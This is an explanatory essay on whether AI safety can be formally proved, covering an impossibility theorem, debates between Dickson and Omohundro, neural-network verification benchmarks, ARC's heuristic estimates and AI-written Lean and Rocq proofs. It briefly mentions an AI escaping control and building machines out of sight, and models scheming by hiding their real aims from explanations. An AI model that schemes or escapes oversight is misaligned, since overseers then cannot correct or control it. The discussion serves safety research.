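*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, as the paper defines these terms. An accurate system never makes a false claim, but may answer "don't know". A group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes it is accurate. A human-level reasoning system has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

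Suppose an AI system *A* judges whether programs halt, and always gives some answer. Somebody writes a program *G* that runs *A* on *G*'s own code. If *A* answers that *G* halts, *G* loops forever. If *A* answers anything else, *G* stops at once. An accurate *A* can therefore never answer that *G* halts, because that answer would be wrong. It must give some other answer, so *G* halts. Anyone who trusts *A* to be accurate can use this argument to prove that *G* halts, which is an answer *A* cannot give. The developers could train a new version of *A* to handle *G*, but somebody could then write a new *G* for that version.

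The same argument applies to a safety checker. Suppose a program *G* does something harmful if the checker calls it harmless, and does nothing harmful otherwise. An accurate checker can never certify *G*, because *G* would then do harm, so *G* goes uncertified even though it never does any harm.

The problem remains even if the conditions are relaxed. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that gives probabilities, which need only be within 0.25 of the truth. If it always finishes, there is still a program that provably halts at least 99% of the time but on which the system must abstain. Adding a time limit doesn't remove the problem either. For any limit of *T* steps, there is a program that a short proof shows will not halt within the limit, but an accurate *A* must run for almost *T* steps before it can output that answer. If the limit is a trillion steps, *A* must run for nearly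 a trillion to reach a conclusion that a person who trusts *A* can prove in a few lines. So the fact that real computers are finite doesn't fully answer this theorem.

These definitions are far from ordinary use. Most people would call a system "human-level" if it did about as well as competent people on a wide range of tasks. Under Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, one missed problem disqualifies it, even if somebody designed the problem around that system. People would fail a similar test. If someone asks an honest woman, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", she can't say "no", because saying it would make it false, and she can't say "yes", because then she wouldn't have answered "no". She has to stay silent, and everyone watching can see that the correct answer is no. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is better than AI in general, and they accept that an accurate,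 trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

Trust is also stricter here than in everyday life, where a client can trust an accountant without expecting infallibility. If the client of an AI system is only 99% sure that *A* is accurate, the argument about *G* makes her about 99% sure that *G* halts, which is not a proof. A second checker could confirm that *G* halts by running it until it stops, because *G* defeats only *A*.

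Accuracy isn't the same as safety, either. A system could make only true statements while helping someone poison a reservoir, and a payment gate can work even if the model behind it is often wrong. For a firm that relies on a gate, the theorem means in practice that the checker must reject some harmless programs like *G*. The firm probably has little use for a program that calls the checker on itself and misbehaves if the result is "safe". Panigrahy and Sharan speculate, however, that systems with general abilities might plausibly come to make such self-referential calls.

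### News that safe AI is impossible

In autumn 2026 several news sites greatly overstated these results. RBC-Ukraine announced in the headline of *8 квадриллионов лет на проверку* ("8 quadrillion years to check") that scientists had proved safe AI impossible, and cited research published in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*. Another Ukrainian site ran the same story under the headline *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been proved mathematically").

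Neither article gives an author or title for the research. The only theorem they mention is Rice's, which he published in that journal in 1953. No newer paper that fits the description has been found, so the research may well be Rice's paper, which predates the term "artificial intelligence".

Both articles correctly report that no program can check arbitrary code and guarantee its behaviour. They then conclude that nobody can guarantee an AI's safety. That doesn't follow, because nobody has to deploy arbitrary code. They add that scientists have given up on proving safety mathematically, although ARIA was still funding that work.

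The 8 quadrillion years in the headline is the time needed to compare every possible route through 30 cities at about a billion routes a second, but finding the shortest route doesn't require comparing them all. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how researchers proved in 2004 that they had found the shortest route through 24,978 places in Sweden. They spread the work over many machines, and it would have taken one computer about 85 years. The Ukrainian articles also warn that six safety settings with ten options each produce a million combinations, but a computer checking a billion a second would get through them all in a thousandth of a second.

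OpEdNews' *Sounding the Alarm on AI Alignment* makes the same unsupported inference, from the impossibility of a universal checker to the impossibility of alignment. Its better argument, which doesn't need the theorem, compares advanced AI with the Apollo software. Nobody proved that software free of bugs either, but a bug might have killed a few astronauts, whereas a failure of advanced AI could affect the whole world. The higher stakes are a reason to want stronger evidence of safety, but they don't suggest that proof is impossible.

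### Dickson's objection: proofs are about symbols

In a 2024 critique of the proposals by Tegmark and Omohundro and by Dalrymple and colleagues, Andrew Dickson accepts that engineers can prove useful facts about software. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, for example, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that flaws in the lander's software would not make it fail. They didn't prove that the lander would reach the ground intact, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop its computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to programming. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

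Dickson argues that a proof applies only to symbols and rules. Anyone who wants to prove something about the world must first describe the world in symbols, and he thinks nobody can do this accurately enough for the threats that matter most. To predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people, he says, researchers would have to simulate the virus and a human body for years of simulated time. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell of 2 billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

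Even a perfect model of the body would need to know what state the body was in at the start. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate a whole brain would need about 1.4 billion terabytes. (The method also involves dissecting the brain, which limits its use on living people.)

Human society looks no easier to model. A chatbot's answer might end up in a private email, on social media or in a political speech, so a developer trying to prove that it would mislead nobody wouldn't know whose minds to model. The developer would also struggle to define "misleading", because a genuine photograph can deceive people when shown out of context.

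Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to help with all this. Dickson agrees that it will probably help people find proofs, but sees less evidence that it will help them build models or collect data. Experts have spent millions of hours on these problems, so adding many AI systems of expert ability might not transform the work. An AI far beyond human ability might transform it, but he thinks it would be too late by then. He also asks how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. He expects this to require intensive, continuous inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

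Dickson also argues that a proof that drones can't crash would be worth a fortune, so somebody would already have produced one if such proofs were remotely practical. Their absence is good evidence that they are difficult, but weaker evidence that they will remain so, because the labour of writing proofs has also kept people from verifying ordinary software, and that labour may be decreasing.

### What Omohundro and Ammann grant

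Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's points but not with the conclusions. He granted that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles. He also expected the move from today's technology to provably safe replacements to be very hard, possibly with loss of life. In a later exchange he accepted that directly verifying the kind of neural network behind current language models is unlikely to be practical. He and Tegmark rely instead on checking what the network proposes.

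In response to the halting problem, he argued that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Similarly, he said that a safety proof for a DNA synthesiser doesn't have to establish what a sequence will do to a human body. A biosafety board can list the permitted sequences, and the proof need only show that the machine will make nothing else. This removes the need for Dickson's simulation of the body, and it is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed for synthesisers.

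But the list is only as good as the board's knowledge of biology. The board would have to consider whether someone could order several permitted fragments and join them into something dangerous. The list would also slow research. There are about 10^120 possible sequences of 200 DNA letters, so nearly every new one a scientist wanted would need the board's approval first.

Omohundro is less convincing on physics. He argues that the known laws cover everything in ordinary human experience and that each branch of engineering already has formal models and rules for safe design. But people can know the laws without being able to calculate what follows from them. Nobody has worked out from particle physics alone how water freezes, for example. Engineers use simplified models that they correct by measurement, and Dickson argues that such models support estimates but not guarantees.

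The problem remains even when everything involved is software. Engineers can prove that a program meets its specification, but it is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because the proof would need a description of that database, including the undiscovered bug. It is easier to prove that a program resists a stated class of attack than to prove that it is no threat to anything else.

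### How cautious a world model can be

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a cautious world model, not an exact one. Their dispute with Dickson is therefore about whether a model can be cautious enough to include the truth and still allow the AI to do anything useful, which depends on the task.

Suppose a delivery robot moves along a hospital corridor at 1 metre per second and can stop within half a second. We can't predict what people in the corridor will do, but we can assume that none of them moves faster than 5 metres per second. In half a second, a person covers at most 2.5 metres and the robot at most 0.5, so if the robot brakes whenever anyone comes within 3 metres, it will stop before they can touch. This proof holds only if the sensors detect everyone in time, including people coming round a corner, and nobody exceeds the assumed speed. A sprinter can reach 12 metres per second. To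 allow for one, the robot would have to brake whenever anyone came within 6.5 metres, so it would hardly move in a busy corridor.

For a chatbot, the same approach fails almost completely. If the model allows for everything a reader might do with an answer, it must include a reader who uses the answer to hurt someone. Almost any useful answer could contribute to some harm, so a chatbot that had to be safe in every case could give very few. To permit more, the developers would need to say how likely each kind of misuse is, which again requires estimating how people behave.

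In her plans for ARIA's programme, Ammann accepts part of Dickson's argument about physical systems and about matching a proof to the machine actually running, and she starts with software. Dickson also thinks verifying code is worthwhile, especially if AI systems will soon run power plants and water treatment works, but he and Omohundro disagree about how much it would protect people. Omohundro hopes that provably secure hardware will eventually let people control how much computing power an AI can use and whether it can copy itself. But an AI that had already escaped could build its own machines out of sight, and Omohundro admits that he doesn't yet understand well how to prevent that.

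## How large a neural network can be verified

The proofs about the water tank and the payment gate hold whatever the neural network does. Proving something about the network itself is harder, and Omohundro accepts that it is unlikely to be practical for current language models. But researchers can verify much smaller networks, and since 2020 they have compared their tools in a yearly competition.

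### What a verifier has to show

A verification problem consists of a fixed network, a region of inputs and a set of allowed outputs. The verifier must either prove that every input in the region gives an allowed output or find one that doesn't. For an image classifier, the region is often every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount *ε* in each pixel. An output is allowed if the correct label still gets the highest score. Researchers call this property local robustness.

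The networks that verifiers handle best consist mostly of weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. If we knew which neurons received positive numbers, the network would reduce to one linear formula, which is easy to check when each input varies within a fixed range. But each neuron may or may not receive a positive number, so 300 neurons have up to 2^300 possible combinations, or about 10^90.

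In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as solving any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, and every known method for such puzzles can take exponentially long in the worst case. (This is still easier than the halting problem, because a computer could always find the answer eventually.)

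Verification is difficult because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be inputs that equal 1 for true and 0 for false. The rule "*a* is true, or *b* is true, or *c* is false" fails only if *a* and *b* are 0 and *c* is 1. ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) equals 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. If we add the outputs of one such neuron for each rule, the total is 0 exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether the total can reach 0 could therefore quickly solve any puzzle of this kind.

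A problem that is hard in the worst case can still have easier instances. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 100 networks made from such puzzles, half with a solution and half without. Four tools got all 100 right.

### Bounds and branches

Most verifiers calculate a range that is certain to contain the output, rather than going through the combinations one by one. If every value in that range is allowed, the property holds. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. The resulting range can be far wider than the range of outputs the network can actually produce.

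If *y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) and *x* is between 0 and 1, then *y* is always 0. Interval arithmetic tracks only each term's range, 0 to 1, so it has to allow for one term being 0 while the other is 1, and it gives *y* a range of −1 to 1. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

One remedy is to cut the input range into *k* equal pieces and treat each separately. Within one piece the two terms can differ by at most 1/*k*, so the range for *y* shrinks to ±1/*k*. Ten pieces are enough to prove that *y* stays within 0.1 of zero, but no number of pieces proves that it equals zero. Cutting each of a network's *d* inputs this way gives *k*^*d* boxes. With ten pieces per input, that means 100,000 boxes for 5 inputs and 10^784 for a 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white image.

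Better tools track how values depend on each other. Many use a zonotope, which *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) defines by writing each value as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms between −1 and 1. In the example, *x* = 0.5 + 0.5*e*. Since *x* is never negative, ReLU leaves it unchanged, so both terms equal 0.5 + 0.5*e* and their difference is exactly 0 without any cuts.

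This works less well if a neuron could be either on or off. Let *x* range from −1 to 1, so that *x* = *e*. No straight line matches ReLU over that range, so the zonotope uses the line 0.25 + 0.5*e* and adds a new error term of up to 0.25 in either direction. Each of the two neurons gets its own new term, and these don't cancel, so the range for *y* becomes −0.5 to 0.5.

Branch-and-bound solves the problem by splitting on the neuron. If *x* is at least 0, both terms equal *x*, and if *x* is at most 0, both equal 0. Either way *y* is 0, so the proof needs only two cases, no matter how finely we would have had to cut the input. In a larger network, the tool splits on one undecided neuron after another (or sometimes on an input) and recalculates the bounds each time, until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. With *m* undecided neurons there may be 2^*m* cases,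 so the bounds must be tight enough to settle most of them early. The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, encloses each undecided ReLU between straight lines and adjusts their slopes to tighten the final bound. It runs much of this computation on graphics chips.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known early success was verifying neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. A prototype uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Each network takes five numbers that describe two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Engineers want to prove, for example, that the network will not advise that the way is clear if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

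These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier techniques could analyse, according to *Reluplex*. Some of the original proof attempts took days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues now use 186 of these problems as a standard test, covering four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within 116 seconds per problem. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

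A failure here means that at least one input in the region gives a forbidden score, and ordinary tests might never have found that input. Even if all ten properties held, that would not prove that two aircraft stay apart. A proof would also need a world model covering how the aircraft turn, how quickly they respond to the advice and how accurate their sensors are.

### The 2026 competition

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the problems came from safeNLP, a set of very small networks. Excluding that set, α,β-CROWN settled 91% of the problems.

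The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the 24 sets.

| Networks | Weights | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller is stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Variants of a sentence stay in the same class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advisory suits the situation | 139 | 47 | 0 |
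| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small pixel changes don't change the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Same | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier, but only 62% of the properties for vision transformers about 1,800 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change. If the region of allowed inputs is small enough, nearly every ReLU stays on or stays off throughout it, and the bounds remain tight. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also multiply uncertain values by each other, which makes the ranges of possible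 values grow quickly.

The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on how it represents its function. For one problem set in the competition, a program rewrote networks to make them harder to verify without changing the functions they compute, much as ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) is an awkward way of writing 0. The two best tools still solved all 120 problems in that set.

The shares for the vision transformers, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet understate what the tools can do with typical images, because the builders of those sets left out cases that a simple method could already prove. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. But this set would seldom expose false proofs, because its builders had also removed most cases with counterexamples. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other sets.

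Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, made 94 such errors, and α,β-CROWN made one, on a set of problems designed to hide counterexamples from the usual searches. Vibecheck, which came second, made none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the network rounds its sums when it runs, so a result very close to the limit may not hold in practice.

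A counterexample is easy to confirm, but accepting a result that none exists usually means trusting the verifier. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require verifiers to produce a proof that other software can check. For now, most of these results fall short of the proof certificates that Dalrymple and colleagues want.

### From small classifiers to frontier models

Even VGG-16 is small compared with a language model. The version of Llama 3.1 that researchers tested in an enclave has 8 billion weights, 58 times as many as VGG-16, and the largest version has 405 billion. The vision transformers are a fairer comparison because their design is similar to a language model's, and the smaller Llama has more than 100,000 times as many weights. These transformers have only two or three layers, and their builders simplified one step to make verification easier. A language model also runs once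 for every token, so a proof about a whole answer might have to cover hundreds of passes through the network. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), a review of 46 studies, lists scaling to large and complex models among the field's persistent gaps.

Even with faster verifiers, proving local robustness would do little to show that a network is safe. Suppose a colour photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, and so consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, and each number may change by at most 1. The region then contains more than 10^1465 images. A proof covers all of them, but they would all look the same to a person. The region excludes photographs of the same object from another angle or with a sticker on it. The proof also assumes that the label is correct. If the developers labelled a stop sign as a speed limit, the network could be proved robust even though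 it misclassified the sign in every image in the region.

The safeNLP set, the closest of these to a chatbot, has a similar limit. Some of its problems concern whether a system recognises that a user is asking if it is human, so that it can answer honestly. A language model turns the question into 30 numbers, and a small classifier uses them to put it in one of two classes. The researchers generated variants of each question and drew a box around the resulting points. A proof shows that the classifier classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new way of asking might fall outside the box. Some of the 662 counterexamples may also be points that no real sentence would produce.

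Some properties come closer to safety. In a group of problems called cersyve, the tools have to prove, as in the water tank proof, that for every state in a bounded space, a controller never leaves a safe set of states once it is inside. Two leading tools and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, half of them by finding counterexamples. But these systems have only two to six state variables, and their networks have only a few thousand weights. The drone proofs in the table also use a neural network to approximate how the drone moves, so they apply to a real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

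### What provability costs in accuracy

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it to keep its bounds tight, but it then makes more mistakes. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers with current methods and tried to verify each on 10,000 test images. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a network labels correctly. Certified accuracy counts only those for which the verifier also proved that no change of up to *ε* per pixel alters the label. Ladner and colleagues give these results:

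| Images and *ε* | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

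CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of things, such as cats and lorries. The best networks that nobody has to verify label more than 99% of them correctly, although they are much larger and usually learn from extra data. With *ε* at 8/255, which is still a slight change to the eye, the certified networks get more than 40% of the unaltered photographs wrong. (Another method adds random noise to the input and gives guarantees that hold with high probability. It can handle larger networks.)

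At 2/255, the wide network has higher ordinary accuracy than the standard network but lower certified accuracy. If all the wide network's undecided cases turned out to be robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, higher than the standard network could reach. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but nobody has been able to prove it. Across the six networks, the verifier ran for the equivalent of about 35 days on cases it never settled.

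### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

A general-purpose verifier doesn't need an explanation of how a network does its job. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such an explanation would make a proof shorter. They trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

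The network has only 64^4 (about 17 million) possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. The researchers studied the weights and found a simple mechanism. The network attends more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each step up), then copies the number it attends to most. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

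One proof uses this mechanism to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The results for these inputs limit how badly the network can do on the rest. This proof takes about 2^25 operations, roughly 4 million times fewer than checking every input, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3% on average. A proof that relies on more of the mechanism takes 2^21 operations but guarantees only 70.2%. Without one of its mathematical refinements, this second proof is about the same length but guarantees only 34.9%.

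Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs both required and provided more understanding of the network, and that a more faithful explanation gave a better bound. The main obstacle was the part of the network they couldn't explain. Suppose a network's output includes 100 leftover terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the terms are unrelated, their sum will usually be around 0.1 in size, but a proof has to cover the worst case, a total of 1. The gap grows as the leftovers from one part of a network pass through the next, and the guaranteed accuracy can fall to almost nothing even though the network works well.

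Later work has extended the method, but not to large models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging whether an explanation of a network is accurate and simple, whatever method produced it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove the need to write each proof by hand. It uses a crosscoder, a second trained network that describes the activity in many layers as a combination of features from one shared list. In principle, this procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes.

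That proof assumes that each layer stretches the errors from earlier layers as much as it could. If every layer could double an error, 30 layers could multiply it by about a billion. Errors also arise when several features affect the same neuron. The researchers trained the crosscoder to keep such features apart on a language model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. One dominant feature then supplied 80% of a neuron's input, up from 30%, but the crosscoder's own error rose by 20%. They obtained meaningful bounds for single layers of one type, but the bound for a whole model still rules nothing out. They say that the procedure isn't yet practical for large models.

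These proofs also make a weaker kind of claim than a robustness proof does. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy over all inputs leaves up to 4.7% of inputs on which the network may do anything, and an attacker would look for those inputs. For a safety guarantee, the researchers would have to replace accuracy with a formal measure of harm and prove a bound very close to perfect.

### Estimates in place of proofs

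The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, would give up the guarantee in order to analyze larger networks. Its heuristic arguments rely on the structure people have found in a network and on the assumption that the rest contains no coincidences. For the 100 leftover terms, this would give an estimated total of around 0.1, whereas a guarantee has to allow for 1. The estimate can be wrong, but anyone who finds more structure can correct it. For example, if *y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) and *x* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, treating the two terms as unrelated suggests that *y* will typically be about 0.4 away from zero. Once somebody notices that the terms are identical, the estimate becomes exactly 0.

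This works in the worst case only if every behaviour of a network has an explanation that the method can find. Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* calls this assumption the no-coincidence principle and acknowledges that counterexamples could be an obstacle. For example, some weights may have no explanation except that they match an average in the data, as with the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth a certain number of pawns.

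In 2025 the group adopted a more concrete goal, which is to understand a network's outputs better than random sampling can. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes this goal and conjectures that a method based on the network's structure can estimate anything sampling can, at least as well. This would matter most for rare failures, which random tests would probably miss but a calculation from the weights might reveal. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the group's work, reports that methods that use the network's internals have already beaten simple random sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs.

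*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) confirms the conjecture in one case, with theory and experiments. For wide, plain networks with random weights, the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s method estimates the average output much more efficiently than sampling. But these networks haven't been trained, so they have none of the learned structure that makes a real model useful or dangerous. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its methods for such networks.

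An estimate of one in a billion also wouldn't be a bound, so a verifier of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues describe couldn't use it to prove that the risk is below *ε*. Some people doubt the method would find the behaviour that worries them most. A contributor to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* points out that scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims, may make no difference to how well a model performs in training. An explanation focused on what matters for performance could leave it out. In a later comment, someone who has returned to ARC says the group has much clearer answers in 2026 than it had a year earlier. ARC's new executive director calls the whole agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

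## What AI-written proofs establish and what they leave to trust

Language models are far too large for today's verifiers, but they have become good at writing proofs, mainly about mathematics and ordinary software. Some of the proofs they wrote in 2026 are so long that nobody will read them. We can rely on such a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, because a small program checks every step. But the program checks only that the proof establishes the claim as written. People still have to make sure that this is the claim they care about, and that the real computer behaves as the proof assumes.

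### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Lean and Rocq are widely used examples.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we first define a whole number *n* as even if there is a whole number *k* for which *n* = 2*k*. Given two even numbers *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b*, the proof then has to supply a whole number *c* and show that *m* + *n* = 2*c*. The right choice is *c* = *a* + *b*, and the only step needed is the rule that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), which is already in the library. If an AI chose *c* = *ab* instead, it could not complete the proof, because 2*a* + 2*b* usually differs from 2*ab*. The completed proof is valid whether the AI reasoned its way to *a* + *b*, guessed it or copied it.

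Authors seldom write out every step. They give commands such as "simplify both sides" or "consider each case", and the proof assistant expands these into a complete proof. A small part of the assistant, called the kernel, then checks that proof against the basic rules of logic. If a command has a bug, the kernel should reject the result. An AI can also learn from the rejections. As Metz explained in the New York Times, AI systems get better at writing Lean code through trial and error.

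Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare using a library of proofs to buying parts off the shelf. Once a theorem is in the library, anyone can use it without understanding its proof, because Lean checks that they are applying it correctly.

### How far AI has cut the cost

Formal proof used to take a lot of expert work. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, from the blockchain company Category, describes a proof from July 2025 that every transaction the company's design accepts can pay its fee. Writing it by hand took four person-weeks. Category now "would not be surprised" if AI agents could do more than 95% of that proof, though this is an expectation, not a measurement. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early stage of this change, when Anthropic's programming agent could complete many difficult steps alone but needed an expert as its "project manager".

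Lean's developers (2026) reported a larger case in June. Ilya Sergey, of the National University of Singapore, verified a safety check built into Move, a programming language for financial contracts. The 39,000-line proof took 27 working days with AI, roughly a quarter of the estimated five to six months without it. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

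According to TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, Claude's agents took 11 days to turn Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a version a computer could check, with only occasional guidance from people. Anthropic had expected this to take several years. The agents proved about 30,300 smaller theorems and used about 29,500 of them. The result is more than five times as long as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared map of the theorem statements, which they used to decide what to prove next.

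Several companies hope to do the same for software, verifying in hours or days what takes experts years by hand. Metz reports that training an AI for this is significantly harder because software is messier than mathematics. Somebody also has to specify how each program should behave before the AI can prove anything about it.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, avoided much of that work by starting from existing tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source libraries, which are collections of code that many other programs reuse. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to some part of a library.

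EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the researchers turned these tests into proofs:

1. They expressed the expected outcome of each test as a mathematical property. For every input under 64 MB, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code).
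2. Claude wrote a proof that the compiled program has this property.
3. Rocq's kernel checked the proof.

Claude succeeded for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not have tested them all. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 750,000 lines per entry point.

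Trying to prove that a program can't crash also exposes bugs that make it crash. RBC-Ukraine reports that the project uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which ordinary tests had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers had little chance of finding it because they mostly try small inputs, which run faster. Claude patched bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected code, but those proofs don't protect anyone still running the old version.

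The property is also modest, since an image decoder that turned every photograph black would satisfy it as long as it didn't crash. Each proof covers the code that the entry point can reach, which may be only part of a library, and EconoTimes stresses that the libraries may have other bugs.

The proofs concern code compiled for RISC-V, one family of processors. Most phones and laptops use other families, so the proofs don't directly apply to the machine code they run. The researchers also assumed that each program runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. Because the proofs cover compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. If the compiler introduced an error that could cause a crash, the proof would fail.

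All these results come from Anthropic, which sells Claude. It is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, as well as the specifications it could not prove, and has invited others to check them.

### A proof that nobody can read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude's help. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every input at which the function equals zero has a real part of 1/2.

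Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the proof's length as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. At ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 24 years to read it. In a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge himself admitted that he has not mastered all the mathematics around it.

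The groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof a day later. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces their statement, which addresses four questions:

- **Is the formal statement of the hypothesis correct?** Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the version in Mathlib.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
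- **Is the proof valid?** Several checkers accepted it, including Lean's own kernel and others that third parties had written in different programming languages.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes Mathlib's version, which was already public by then, so nobody could have worded it to suit this proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out the simplest way to cheat, which is to assume the hypothesis somewhere in the 17 million lines. One checker he ran took 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and another took about 28 minutes.

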